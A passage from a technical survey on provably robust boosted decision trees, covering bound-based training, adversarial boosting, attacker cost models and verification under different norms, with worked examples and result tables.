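If a point can reach both sides of the new threshold, the attacker chooses whether the jump $w_r$ applies. The choice depends only on the sign of $y_iw_r$. The attacker puts the point on the right if $y_iw_r$ is negative and on the left otherwise. When $w_r$ is positive, these points therefore end up on the left if they are from class $+1$ and on the right if they are from class $-1$. When $w_r$ is negative, the sides are swapped.

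The algorithm can therefore solve the problem twice, once for $w_r\ge0$ and once for $w_r<0$. In each case it knows which leaf every point will end up in, and the loss is an ordinary weighted sum of exponentials. If $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the total weights of the two classes in a leaf, the best output for that leaf is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{W_+}{W_-},$$

provided that the resulting jump has the assumed sign. Andriushchenko and Hein reach the solution by updating $w_l$ and $w_r$ in turn, and then keep whichever case gives the lower loss.

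Feature C from the previous section shows the effect. With the threshold at 0.5, one point from class $-1$ is safely on the left, one from class $+1$ is safely on the right, and three from each class are ambiguous. All weights are 1 before the first tree, so the total loss is 8. If $w_r$ is positive, the attack leaves three points from class $+1$ and one from class $-1$ in the left leaf, and the reverse in the right leaf. The formula then gives $+0.55$ on the left and $-0.55$ on the right, so the jump is negative, which is a contradiction. If $w_r$ is negative, the attack leaves only class $-1$ in the left leaf and only class $+1$ in the right leaf, so the jump is positive, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is $w_r=0$, which means no split.

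The modified XGBoost, by contrast, would accept this split. No point can cross the threshold on feature B, where the formula gives leaf values of $-0.55$ and $+0.55$ and the loss falls from 8 to 6.93.

In practice a leaf often contains only one class, and the formula then gives an infinite output. Andriushchenko and Hein limit leaf values to between about $-1$ and $+1$. They found that this noticeably helped as regularisation but tended to increase the number of trees needed.

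### Why the leaf problem is convex

For any fixed split, the worst-case loss is provably convex in the leaf values, so any local minimum is also a global one and a simple search finds the best values.

1. For a fixed perturbation, an input ends up in a fixed leaf, so its margin is a linear function of the leaf values.
2. The attacker takes the lowest of these margins. The minimum of several linear functions is concave.
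3. A convex, decreasing loss applied to a concave function gives a convex function, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

The argument covers leaf values but not the choice of features and thresholds. Finding the best tree as a whole is NP-complete even without an attacker, so the algorithm remains greedy.

Convexity also makes shrinkage safe. Shrinkage is a common technique in which boosting adds only a fraction $\alpha$ of each new tree, by multiplying its leaf values by $\alpha$. If adding the full tree lowers the bound, then adding the fraction lowers it too, because the new bound is at most a weighted average of the bound with the full tree and the bound without it, and this average is below the bound without it.

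### Pruning and the guarantee

A greedy split lowers the worst-case loss that the algorithm calculates at its node, but not always the worst-case loss of the whole tree. An attacker may be able to move the same point to leaves in several branches, and the point's worst-case loss is the highest loss among them.

Suppose a split lowers the loss of one point by 0.7 and raises that of another by 0.5. Judged only at its own node, the split reduces the total loss by 0.2. But if the attacker can still send the first point to a leaf in another branch where its loss is as high as before, that point's worst-case loss doesn't fall, and the split raises the total by 0.5.

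Andriushchenko and Hein therefore prune each finished tree from the leaves up, judging splits by the bound for the whole tree. Pruning can leave only the stump at the root, though they report that this hardly ever happens. At the root there are no other branches, so the local loss equals the loss of the whole tree.

They conclude that every new tree lowers the bound on the training loss, though strictly no tree raises it, and it falls whenever a single stump can lower it. For example, if feature A from the previous section were the only feature, the best leaf values would be zero and the loss would stay at 8.

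The bound on the loss also limits the number of errors. If the tree-by-tree sum for a point is zero or less, the point's exponential loss is at least 1. The average loss is therefore at least the share of training points that the tree-by-tree bound fails to certify, and that share is at least the robust error on the training data. The limit can be loose at first. After the split on feature B, the average loss is 0.87, while only two of the eight points (0.25) are misclassified under attack.

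These results do not apply to new inputs. Even with the exact loss, the robust stumps had a higher robust test error than Chen and colleagues' stumps on one of eight datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein explain that Chen and colleagues' method uses a different loss, and that minimising the loss on training data does not guarantee the best result on test data.

### Training time and several classes

For each feature, the algorithm tries up to $2n$ thresholds and may have to go through all $n$ points for each one, so training time grows with $n^2$ in the worst case, compared with $n\log n$ for XGBoost. For 60,000 training points, $n^2$ is 3.6 billion and $n\log_2 n$ is just under a million, although the constant factors also matter. With the exact loss for stumps, the time per feature grows with $n^2T\log T$, because the algorithm must also account for the existing stumps. Replacing the exact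 loss with the tree-by-tree bound cut training time for stumps to about a quarter on average and gave nearly the same robust error.

To handle $K$ classes, Andriushchenko and Hein train $K$ ensembles, each of which separates one class from all the others. An attacker has to use the same perturbation against all $K$, but the training objective uses the worst perturbation for each ensemble separately. This can only overstate the total loss, and it means the ensembles can be fitted independently and in parallel. However, it adds a second source of slack to the bound, so training is no longer exact even for stumps.

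Certifying an input with true class $y$ requires comparing the score $F_y$ with the score $F_c$ of every other class $c$. The difference $F_y-F_c$ is an ensemble of $2T$ trees, so the two-class methods apply unchanged. With ten classes this takes nine checks, and the lowest margin must be positive in each. The checks remain exact for stumps.

### Counting errors under attack instead

Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, reduce the computation by fitting trees to a simpler loss, the adversarial 0/1 loss. It counts the training points that an attacker can move into any leaf with the wrong class. Vos and Verwer's optimal trees minimise the same loss, but Guo and colleagues' algorithm, FPRDT (Fast Provably Robust Decision Tree), does so greedily, without a combinatorial solver.

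For each training point, the algorithm stores the number of leaves within the attacker's reach that predict the wrong class. When it considers splitting a leaf, it uses this count to check whether the attacker can already reach a wrong leaf elsewhere in the tree. If so, the split can't protect the point, and the algorithm ignores that point when choosing the split. GROOT keeps no such count and judges each split only by the points at that node.

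The remaining points fall into six groups, according to their class and whether they can reach only the left child, only the right child or both. The six group sizes determine the number of errors for each of the four ways of labelling the two children. As the threshold moves to the right, a point changes from "right only" to "both" and later from "both" to "left only". Each change takes one subtraction and one addition, so the time per threshold does not depend on the number of points. FPRDT tests the same thresholds as GROOT, and sorting them is again the slowest step, so training time grows as $n\log n$.

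On the invented dataset, a tree without splits makes four errors. Splitting at 0.5, with a different label on each side, gives eight errors on feature A, two on B and six on C, so the algorithm splits on B.

FPRDT accepts a split only if it lowers the number of errors for the whole tree. The robust error on the training data therefore cannot rise as the tree grows, and the guarantee needs no pruning. However, the algorithm stops when no single split removes an error, even if two splits together would. The trees also stay fairly small. GROOT's trees were about 1.8 times as deep on average across 18 datasets.

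Guo and colleagues also proved that the worst-case Gini impurity corresponds to a *lower* limit on a worst-case squared loss. The impurity is computed with each point in one leaf after the attack, but a real attacker can choose the worst leaf within reach, so the loss can be high even when the impurity is low. In their experiments, the robust training error of GROOT and of Chen and colleagues' single trees sometimes rose as the trees grew, for example on pairs of classes from the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

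### PRAdaBoost and its convergence result

PRAdaBoost, the boosting method in the same paper, combines such trees as in AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm. Each tree $h_t$ answers $+1$ or $-1$ and has a single voting weight $\alpha_t$, so the ensemble is $F(x)=\sum_t\alpha_th_t(x)$. The method minimises the same tree-by-tree bound as Andriushchenko and Hein's. With exponential loss, the bound is a product with one factor per tree:

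$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \prod_t e^{-y\alpha_th_t(x+\delta)}\ \le\ \prod_t\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} e^{-y\alpha_th_t(x+\delta)}.$$

All training points start with the same weight. In each round, FPRDT fits a tree to the weighted adversarial 0/1 loss. Let $e_t$ be the share of the total weight that belongs to points the attacker can make this tree misclassify. The tree's voting weight is

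$$\alpha_t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-e_t}{e_t}.$$

The algorithm then multiplies a point's weight by $e^{\alpha_t}$ if the attacker can make the tree misclassify that point, and by $e^{-\alpha_t}$ otherwise. When $e_t=0.2$, for example, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.69, so the weights of the vulnerable points double and those of the others halve. The two groups then have equal total weight, and the next tree has to do better on the points where the last one was vulnerable. Training stops early if $e_t$ exceeds one half.

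The convergence theorem limits the robust error on the training data after $T$ rounds:

$$\text{robust training error}\ \le\ \exp\Big(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\tfrac12-e_t\big)^2\Big).$$

If every tree has a weighted robust error of 0.4, the limit after 100 trees is $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, and after 200 trees it is 1.8%. The proof uses the tree-by-tree bound, so the same limit applies to the share of training points that this bound fails to certify.

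The result depends on finding a tree with $e_t$ below one half in every round, and an attacker can make this impossible. When the boxes around training points with different labels overlap, boosting gives these points more and more weight, $e_t$ approaches one half, and the limit stops falling before it reaches zero. The theorem still holds but no longer guarantees a low error.

It also doesn't cover new inputs. Guo and colleagues left it to future work to study how well the method generalises. They use "provably robust" for methods that minimise the worst-case loss or an upper limit on it, so the term does not mean that any particular prediction is safe.

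In their experiments, PRAdaBoost and Andriushchenko and Hein's method had similar accuracy under attack, and PRAdaBoost trained about ten times faster.

### Later methods and other guarantees

Both methods rely on the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change each feature independently by up to $\varepsilon$. Other norms limit the perturbation as a whole. Under the ℓ1 norm, for example, the sizes of the changes to all features must add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so a large change to one feature leaves less for the rest. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that exact verification under this norm is NP-complete even for stumps. The attacker faces a knapsack problem, in which each threshold has a weight (the change needed to cross it) and a value (the drop in the margin).

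Wang and colleagues divide the perturbation budget into small units and go through the features one at a time, recording the lowest margin for each amount of budget used. They round in the attacker's favour, so the result is a valid lower limit on the margin, and they train new stumps to raise it. For deeper trees, they reduce each point's remaining budget as the point crosses thresholds on its way down the tree. Like Andriushchenko and Hein, they account for the earlier trees by adding up each tree's worst output. They also found it important to start with a small budget and increase it during training.

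*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) replaces the worst case with an average over random noise. Its model predicts the class that a stump ensemble outputs most often when noise is added to the input. Grouping the stumps by feature makes the groups' outputs independent, so the algorithm can compute the exact probability $p$ of the correct class without sampling. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction stays correct under every perturbation with Euclidean length below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, this bound is 0.32.

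This length limits the combined change to all features, so the guarantee is not comparable with an ℓ∞ budget of the same size. For example, changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4. To train such models, Horváth and colleagues fit the stumps to the noisy inputs and add two boosting schemes intended to increase the certified distances.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) restricts the model so that the worst case is easy to compute. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced the idea for trees that vote by majority. If two trees use the same feature, their thresholds on it must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so a change to that feature can affect only one of them. The worst perturbations for different trees then involve different features, and an ℓ∞ attacker can combine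 them, so the tree-by-tree sum is the exact minimum. The two stumps in the example break the rule because their thresholds are 0.2 apart and $2\varepsilon$ is 0.4. The restriction makes a model easy to verify but does not by itself make it robust.

Much recent work on "robust boosting" addresses noisy training data rather than features altered by an attacker. *ITBoost* (2026) describes a major line of research on loss functions that reduce the influence of wrong labels and outliers, and the guarantees in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) concern noisy labels. The two aims can conflict. Some losses designed for noisy labels give almost no weight to points that stay difficult, whereas the methods of Andriushchenko and Hein and of Guo and colleagues give more weight to any point they cannot defend, including one with a wrong label.

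## Does adding adversarial examples to the training data help boosted trees?

Adversarial training, an older approach, changes the training data instead of how the algorithm scores splits or sets leaf values, as the methods described so far do. It attacks the model during training, adds the altered inputs (adversarial examples) to the training set with their correct labels, and trains on them with ordinary boosting. In most experiments this makes boosted trees more robust, but less so than training on a proven bound, and some of the gains shrink or disappear under exact verification.

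### Adversarial boosting

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) introduced the approach for boosted trees, called it "adversarial boosting", and tested it on telling 2s from 6s in MNIST. The attacker could change up to 28 of the 784 pixels by any amount (an ℓ0 budget), which is too few to make a handwritten 2 look like a 6.

Each round of boosting has three steps:

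1. Attack the current ensemble at each of the 11,876 original training images, looking for the lowest margin within the budget.
2. Add the altered images to the originals, which doubles the training set.
3. Fit the next tree to the doubled set, then discard the altered images.

Over 1,000 rounds, the ensemble learned from more than 11 million altered images, but never from more than 24,000 images at a time.

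The attack runs nearly 12,000 times per round, so it has to be fast. At each step, it greedily makes the single pixel change that lowers the margin most. To find that change, it walks down each tree once and records the leaves that a one-pixel change can reach, skipping any branch that would require changing a second pixel.

The hardened ensemble needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4. Its clean error was 0.20%, versus 0.25% for the ordinary ensemble, a difference of one test image. For each of 100 test images, Kantchelian and colleagues then looked for the smallest perturbation that would change the prediction. Under the ℓ0 norm, the hardened ensemble was the most robust model in their comparison, which included a neural network. Under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, it was clearly easier to fool than the ordinary ensemble.

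The losses under the other norms are better established than the ℓ0 gain. A MILP solver found the exact smallest perturbations for the ordinary ensemble, but it was still running after a day on the hardened one. For the hardened ensemble, Kantchelian and colleagues therefore reported the smallest perturbations found within an hour. If smaller ones exist, the ℓ0 gain is smaller than reported and the losses are larger.

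The choice of attack probably explains part of these losses. An ℓ0 attacker can set a pixel to any value, so a threshold of 0.5 is as easy to cross as one of 0.01. Training against this attacker therefore doesn't favor thresholds farther from the data, which protect a model under the ℓ∞ norm.

### Trees that later rounds cannot revise

Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation. Boosting never revises a finished tree, so the fragile trees from the first rounds remain in the final model, and only the later trees learn from the later adversarial examples. A neural network doesn't have this problem because every training step can adjust the whole model.

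In the invented dataset from the earlier sections, feature A classifies all eight points correctly without an attack and none under attack, while feature B gets six right either way. Suppose XGBoost adds one stump per round, with the same settings as before and no shrinkage. There is no model to attack before the first round, so the first stump splits on A. Each later round trains on the eight original points and eight attacked copies.

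| Round | Split | Leaf values (left, right) | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −1, +1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | B | −0.78, +0.78 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | A | +0.66, −0.66 | 6 | 6 |

The third stump cancels two-thirds of the first. The ensemble now classifies six points correctly under attack, but choosing splits by the robust scores gives the same result with a single stump on B. Later trees can therefore correct an early mistake, but only by adding an opposite tree, and real data with hundreds of features can require many such corrections.

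Chen and colleagues support their explanation by comparing adversarial boosting with their own method on the same MNIST task, with the same number and depth of trees. Their split score raised the average smallest ℓ∞ perturbation from 0.064 to 0.315, as computed by the MILP solver. But they trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, while Kantchelian and colleagues trained against ℓ0 perturbations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of leaving trees unrevised from the effect of training against a different norm.

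### The cube attack and a fairer test

Andriushchenko and Hein removed the mismatch by running adversarial training with an ℓ∞ attack of their own, the cube attack. It is a random search that needs only the model's output:

1. Select each feature with probability 0.5, and add either $+2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ to it at random.
2. Clip any feature that has left the permitted range, which puts each changed feature exactly $\varepsilon$ above or below its original value, or at the edge of the valid range.
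3. Keep the new input if its margin is lower than before. Otherwise, return to the previous one.

The search never tries values between these extremes, so it can miss a perturbation that works only in the middle of the range. Andriushchenko and Hein considered this unlikely at the budgets they used.

In each round of boosting, they ran ten steps of the attack, starting from the perturbation found in the previous round, and trained on equal numbers of original and altered points. They compared the resulting ensembles with ordinary ones and with ensembles trained on the tree-by-tree bound. The table gives the robust error for trees of depth 4 on six of their eight datasets. In each cell, the first figure comes from a 20-step cube attack and the second from an exact solver.

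| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Bound-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 81.0% / 81.0% | 19.7% / 27.0% | 6.6% / 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 51.3% / 55.2% | 45.5% / 46.8% | 35.7% / 35.7% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 89.6% / 89.6% | 15.1% / 15.1% | 3.8% / 3.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandal or sneaker | 0.1 | 84.0% / 99.8% | 13.2% / 14.1% | 7.7% / 8.0% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 100 or roadworks | 8/255 | 5.8% / 6.0% | 5.7% / 8.4% | 4.7% / 4.7% |
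| Traffic signs, speed limit 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 31.1% / 31.4% | 24.7% / 26.7% | 20.9% / 20.9% |

Adversarial training reduced the exact robust error on seven of the eight datasets, often by a large amount. On the MNIST task, it fell from 89.6% to 15.1%, so adversarial training can work when the norms match, even though early trees are not revised. Bound-based training still did better on all eight datasets, and its clean error on MNIST was also lower, at 0.7% compared with 2.3% for adversarial training.

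Boosting doesn't revise early trees, but that doesn't fully explain this gap. Andriushchenko and Hein used validation data to choose the number of trees, and on five datasets the best adversarially trained ensemble had six trees or fewer, while the bound-based ensembles had between 9 and 148. If fragile early trees were the only problem, adding more trees should have helped compensate for them.

The later trees are probably fragile too. Adversarial training still uses an ordinary split score, which treats each altered copy as another fixed point. A new threshold only has to work for the copies the attack found, and an attacker can then choose a different perturbation. On the MNIST task, the adversarially trained ensemble still had many thresholds close to 0 and 1, while nearly all of the bound-based ensemble's thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7.

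Early trees do seem to matter when the trees are stumps. Adversarial training made boosted stumps usefully robust only when Andriushchenko and Hein used a small shrinkage factor (0.1), which reduces each early stump's contribution and so leaves less for later stumps to cancel. Even then, the exact robust error on the MNIST task was 22.5%, compared with 9.2% for stumps trained on the exact worst-case loss.

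### Minimising a lower or an upper limit

Andriushchenko and Hein also object to adversarial training in principle, because it minimises only a lower limit on the worst-case loss:

$$\text{loss under attack}\ \le\ \text{true worst-case loss}\ \le\ \text{tree-by-tree bound}.$$

Training can reduce the loss under a particular attack either by making the model robust or by making harmful perturbations harder for that attack to find. Reducing an upper bound on the worst-case loss rules out the second possibility. One paper concludes that adversarial training "should not be used" for boosted trees.

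This argument depends on how tight the bound is, because a very loose bound would push training towards needlessly cautious models. Andriushchenko and Hein note that for neural networks, adversarial training usually gives lower error under attack, and much lower clean error, than methods with proven guarantees. For boosted trees of depth 4, bound-based training had lower error than adversarial training on all eight datasets, even when error was measured with the cube attack.

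The loophole appears in the first traffic-sign task. At depth 4, adversarial training seems to make almost no difference under attack (5.7% against 5.8%), but the exact solver shows that it raised the robust error from 6.0% to 8.4%. At depth 8, adversarial training looks more robust than bound-based training under the cube attack, with errors of 6.1% and 10.5%, but the exact errors are 13.3% and 10.6%.

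### Retraining on Square Attack examples

In July 2026, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* reported more favourable results for XGBoost and random forests on two security datasets, one of phishing web addresses and one of network traffic (UNSW-NB15). Its defence alters training examples using Square Attack, another random search that keeps changes only if they increase the model's loss. It adds enough of these altered examples to equal 25% of the original training set, then retrains the model.

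The features have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.3. The study measures robustness as accuracy under attack, averaged over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.3. Each figure comes from 300 test inputs, with 150 queries to the model per attack.

| Dataset | Model | Before retraining | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | +0.383 |
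| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | −0.049 |
| Network traffic | XGBoost | about 0.30 | +0.075 |
| Network traffic | Random forest | 0.184 | +0.156 |

Retraining lowered clean accuracy only slightly, by 0.1 percentage points for XGBoost on phishing and 0.7 for the random forest on network traffic. The study attributes the fall for the phishing random forest to altered examples that were too extreme for an already fairly robust model, and recommends tuning their budget. However, these are single runs, and the fall of 0.049 is only about twice the difference between this forest's score before retraining and the 0.793 that the same kind of forest scored before retraining in the study's main comparison.

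The averages for network traffic also make the models look better than they are. A model that always predicts the same class could score at least 0.5 at every budget, while both models stay below 0.4 after retraining. At the full budget of 0.3, the retrained random forest classifies 7% of inputs correctly.

The study did not verify any of these models exactly. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so a rise after retraining does not prove that the model became more robust. The evaluation also uses the same attack that generated the training examples. Two other attacks provide a partial check, and on network traffic XGBoost improved against both, by 0.045 and 0.081. But one estimates gradients, which works badly on the step-shaped output of boosted trees, and the other was run on only 120 test inputs.

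Andriushchenko and Hein's largest gains under attack remained under exact verification, so the gain of 0.383 for XGBoost on phishing probably reflects some real improvement. The gain of 0.075 on network traffic is much less certain, because it is about the size of the gap between the attack's result (19.7%) and the exact solver's (27.0%) for their adversarially trained breast-cancer model.

Retraining on adversarial examples rebuilds every tree, so no fragile early trees remain from the old model. But the added examples target the old model, and the new one may have weaknesses they do not cover. Andriushchenko and Hein instead attacked the current ensemble in every boosting round.

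The tree-by-tree bound would be a quick first check. For the adversarially trained ensembles of depth 4, it was within one percentage point of the exact robust error. But those ensembles had at most 40 trees, and the bound could be much looser for the 200-tree models in the 2026 study.

### Other ways of adding training data

Some defences add altered data to the training set without attacking the model first. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Lindqvist, 2023) trains XGBoost on the original inputs and on inverted copies, in which each feature value $a$ becomes $1-a$. The deployed system inverts every input before classifying it. Attackers who did not know about the inversion often failed completely, even where they could always fool ordinary and robustly trained models.

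Such a result is little evidence about robust error, which assumes that the attacker knows the whole system. Inverting the input only mirrors the thresholds, so the deployed system is still a tree ensemble that an informed attacker can target directly. Lindqvist tested informed attackers on Fashion-MNIST, using a version that classifies four transformed copies of each image and requires at least two of the classifications to agree. It reached over 95% accuracy on examples from some attacks, but this was again measured only against specific attacks and doesn't prove robustness to others.

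In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the training data, train many small models on different subsets of the features, and use a random selection of those models for each prediction. Their method works with any type of classifier. They measure robustness by the number of queries that one attack needs to find a harmful input. A higher number means the attack is harder to carry out, but does not show that no harmful input exists. Verifying such a system is also harder, because the same input can receive different predictions and a proof would have to cover every possible selection of models.

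## Which perturbations should the model be trained to withstand?

Every method described so far takes the attacker's limits as given, so whoever trains the model has to set them beforehand. Most methods use one budget ε for all features, a convention from research on images. A model trained against the wrong limits can be as easy to fool as an ordinary model.

### One budget for every feature

A single ε for all features suits scaled pixels such as those in MNIST, because all 784 features measure brightness on the same scale and an attacker can lighten a pixel as easily as darken it. Changes within a small ε also leave the digit recognisable.

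Tabular features differ in all these respects. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraud detector that uses a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. Raising the amount from $200 to $2,000 is a large change, but a fraudster can still make it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has no natural size, though it costs the fraudster something.

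Scaling the features to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem. If the largest transaction in the data is $10,000, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of $1,000. A single outlier of $100,000 would raise the allowed change to $10,000, even though the attacker's abilities haven't changed.

Direction matters too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that a malware author can remove a digital signature far more easily than add one from Microsoft. (This is a different Chen from the author of the four-case split score.)

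### A separate interval for each feature

The smallest departure from a single ε is to give each feature its own limits, as GROOT does. The attacker can then move feature $j$ anywhere in the interval

$$[\,x_j-l_j,\ x_j+h_j\,],$$

where $l_j$ limits decreases and $h_j$ limits increases. Chen, Wang and colleagues sort each direction of change into one of four cost categories, from negligible to high, and allow smaller changes in the costlier categories. They consider money, lost functionality and the risk of looking suspicious. Their general definition also lets the interval depend on the data point, so that benign points, for example, stay fixed.

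The attacker can still change each feature independently, so the exact method for stumps and the tree-by-tree bound both work. If each feature's limit is the same in both directions, software that accepts only one ε also works once the features are rescaled. Multiplying a feature by five has the same effect as dividing its limit by five, and it doesn't otherwise change which splits a tree can make.

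Chen, Wang and colleagues also replace the four-case score. For each candidate split, their algorithm assigns the ambiguous points one at a time, putting each on the side that gives the split a worse score. This is still a heuristic, but on four datasets it found a more harmful arrangement than the four cases did for 88% to almost 100% of the splits.

They tested the method on Twitter spam, using 25 features of the links in each tweet and of the account that posted it. Some features are harder for a spammer to change than others. A spammer can easily add steps to a chain of redirects but can hardly shorten the geographical distance between the servers. A MILP solver found the lowest-cost successful attack on each model. The cost of an attack was the sum of its changes to the scaled features, weighted 1 for negligible-cost changes, 2 for low-cost and 4 for medium-cost ones. High-cost changes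 were forbidden.

| Training | Accuracy | Benign links flagged | Average attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Four-case score, ε = 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Four-case score, ε = 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| Four-case score, ε = 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Intervals of 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Intervals of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

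The intervals are in order of rising cost category. The paper's headline result, a 10.6-fold increase in attack cost, compares the fifth row with the first. Comparing the fifth row with the second is fairer, because their accuracy is almost the same, and it shows an increase of about a third. A single ε of 0.1 produced the highest attack cost in the table, but the model flagged 12% of benign links.

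These figures don't isolate the effect of the intervals, because the last two models also used the new split algorithm. The protection is also modest in absolute terms, since a cost of 0.106 is equivalent to moving one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range.

### Rules, prices and a shared budget

Separate intervals have a weakness that Kireev and colleagues criticise: an attacker who changes every feature to its limit pays no more than one who changes a single feature. The attacker in *Treant* has to pay for each change out of a total budget $K$. A set of rules lists the possible changes, each in the form

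$$[a,b]\ \xrightarrow{\ f\ }_{k}\ [\delta_l,\delta_u].$$

A rule lets the attacker add any amount between $\delta_l$ and $\delta_u$ to feature $f$ if $f$ lies between $a$ and $b$. This uses $k$ of the attacker's budget. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and as often as the budget allows. Rules can also replace one category with another, which a distance cannot describe well.

For data on credit-card defaults, one rule adds up to 20,000 Taiwan dollars to a customer's credit limit if the limit is below 200,000. Another shortens a payment delay by one month. Each use takes 10 units of the budget, so a budget of 30 is enough to raise a limit from 100,000 to 160,000, or to raise it once and shorten a delay by two months. The amounts vary more widely in the census data, where changing a person's status from divorced to never married takes 1 unit and adding up to four hours to the working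 week takes 100.

During training, Treant records how much of the attacker's budget has been used on each training point, and the attacker can use only the remainder at later splits. Treant doesn't record the size of earlier changes, so it doesn't let any path test the same changeable feature twice.

As the tree grows, the algorithm also has to stop the attacker from gaining by switching attacks. In the earlier example, with leaf values −1.5 and 1.6, the attacker can send one of the seven training points to either side of the root. This point has the label 0, so its loss is higher on the right, and the total loss under attack (the sum of squared errors) is 3.7. An ordinary split of the right leaf creates two leaves with values 1 and 2, and the point would land in the first. The attacker now does more damage by leaving the point on the left, and the total loss rises to 3.75. Treant prevents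 this by requiring the point's loss on the right to stay at least as high as on the left. The first new leaf then gets the value 1.5 instead of 1, and the total loss falls to 3. Andriushchenko and Hein's pruning addresses the same problem after the tree is finished.

The *Treant* study tested each resulting model by enumerating every relevant attack within the budget used to train it. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

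| Dataset and budget | Adversarial boosting | Four-case score | Treant forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality, 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default, 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Treant has a clear lead, but some of it may come from combining its trees in a random forest, since ordinary forests also tended to withstand attacks better than ordinary boosted ensembles. Treant's rules also make training slow. According to Vos and Verwer, each additional rule doubles the training time in the worst case.

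### Limits that depend on what the attacker gains

A fraudster will spend more to get a $2,000 payment approved than a $200 one. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of an attack as its gain $g$ minus its cost $c$, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin $\tau$. If changing the features doesn't affect the gain, this amounts to a separate budget for each input:

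$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau.$$

With $\tau=0$, the two payments have budgets of $2,000 and $200. The cost function adds up the costs of the individual changes, and an increase can cost a different amount from a decrease. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's exact costs, because a model that is robust at an underestimate of them is also robust at the true costs.

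Kireev and colleagues attacked boosted trees and other models with a greedy search that favours the changes that raise the model's score most per dollar. Their defence needs gradients, so it works for neural networks but not for trees, although the definition does not rule out trees. Chen, Wang and colleagues' intervals can vary by data point, so they could widen with the size of the payment, but the Twitter experiment used the same intervals for every input.

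One of their baselines does carry over directly to boosted trees. It zeroes every feature that the attacker can change, both in training and in use. The attacker then cannot influence the prediction, so the model needs no verification against that attacker.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Payment fraud (IEEE-CIS) | 75.5% | 68.5% |
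| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Removing these features barely reduced accuracy on the Twitter data, so Kireev and colleagues didn't test a defence on that dataset. On the other two datasets, robust training is worthwhile only if it keeps accuracy above the values in the right-hand column.

### Other norms

Verification is harder when all features share a limit on the total perturbation than when each feature has its own limit. If each change counts toward the shared limit in proportion to its size, the total is a weighted ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed features, so it fits an attacker who can tamper with only a few of them.

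The choice of norm changes which inputs are safe. The table gives the lowest margins for two inputs of the three-stump ensemble from the first section.

| Attacker's limit | Input 7, at (0.5, 0.45) | Input 2, at (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | −2 | 1 |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | −2 | 1 |
| ℓ1, 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ0, one feature | 1 | −2 |

To flip input 7, the attacker must change $x_1$ by 0.05 and $x_2$ by slightly more than 0.05. The sum is just over 0.1, which exceeds the ℓ1 attacker's limit, but the Euclidean length is only about 0.07, which is within the ℓ2 attacker's limit. Input 2 is far from every threshold, so only the attacker who can set a feature to any value can flip it.

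For a single tree, verification stays easy under all these norms. Wang and colleagues compute how far the input would have to move in each feature to enter a leaf's box, and take the norm of these distances. The attacker can reach the leaf if that norm is within the budget. Checking every leaf takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features.

Stump ensembles differ more from norm to norm. Andriushchenko and Hein's fast exact method depends on the ℓ∞ norm, and exact verification under ℓ1 is NP-complete, as explained earlier. The same holds for ℓ2, but under ℓ0 verification is easy again. Let $d_k$ be the largest drop in the margin that the attacker can cause by changing feature $k$ alone. An attacker who can change $K$ features picks those with the largest drops:

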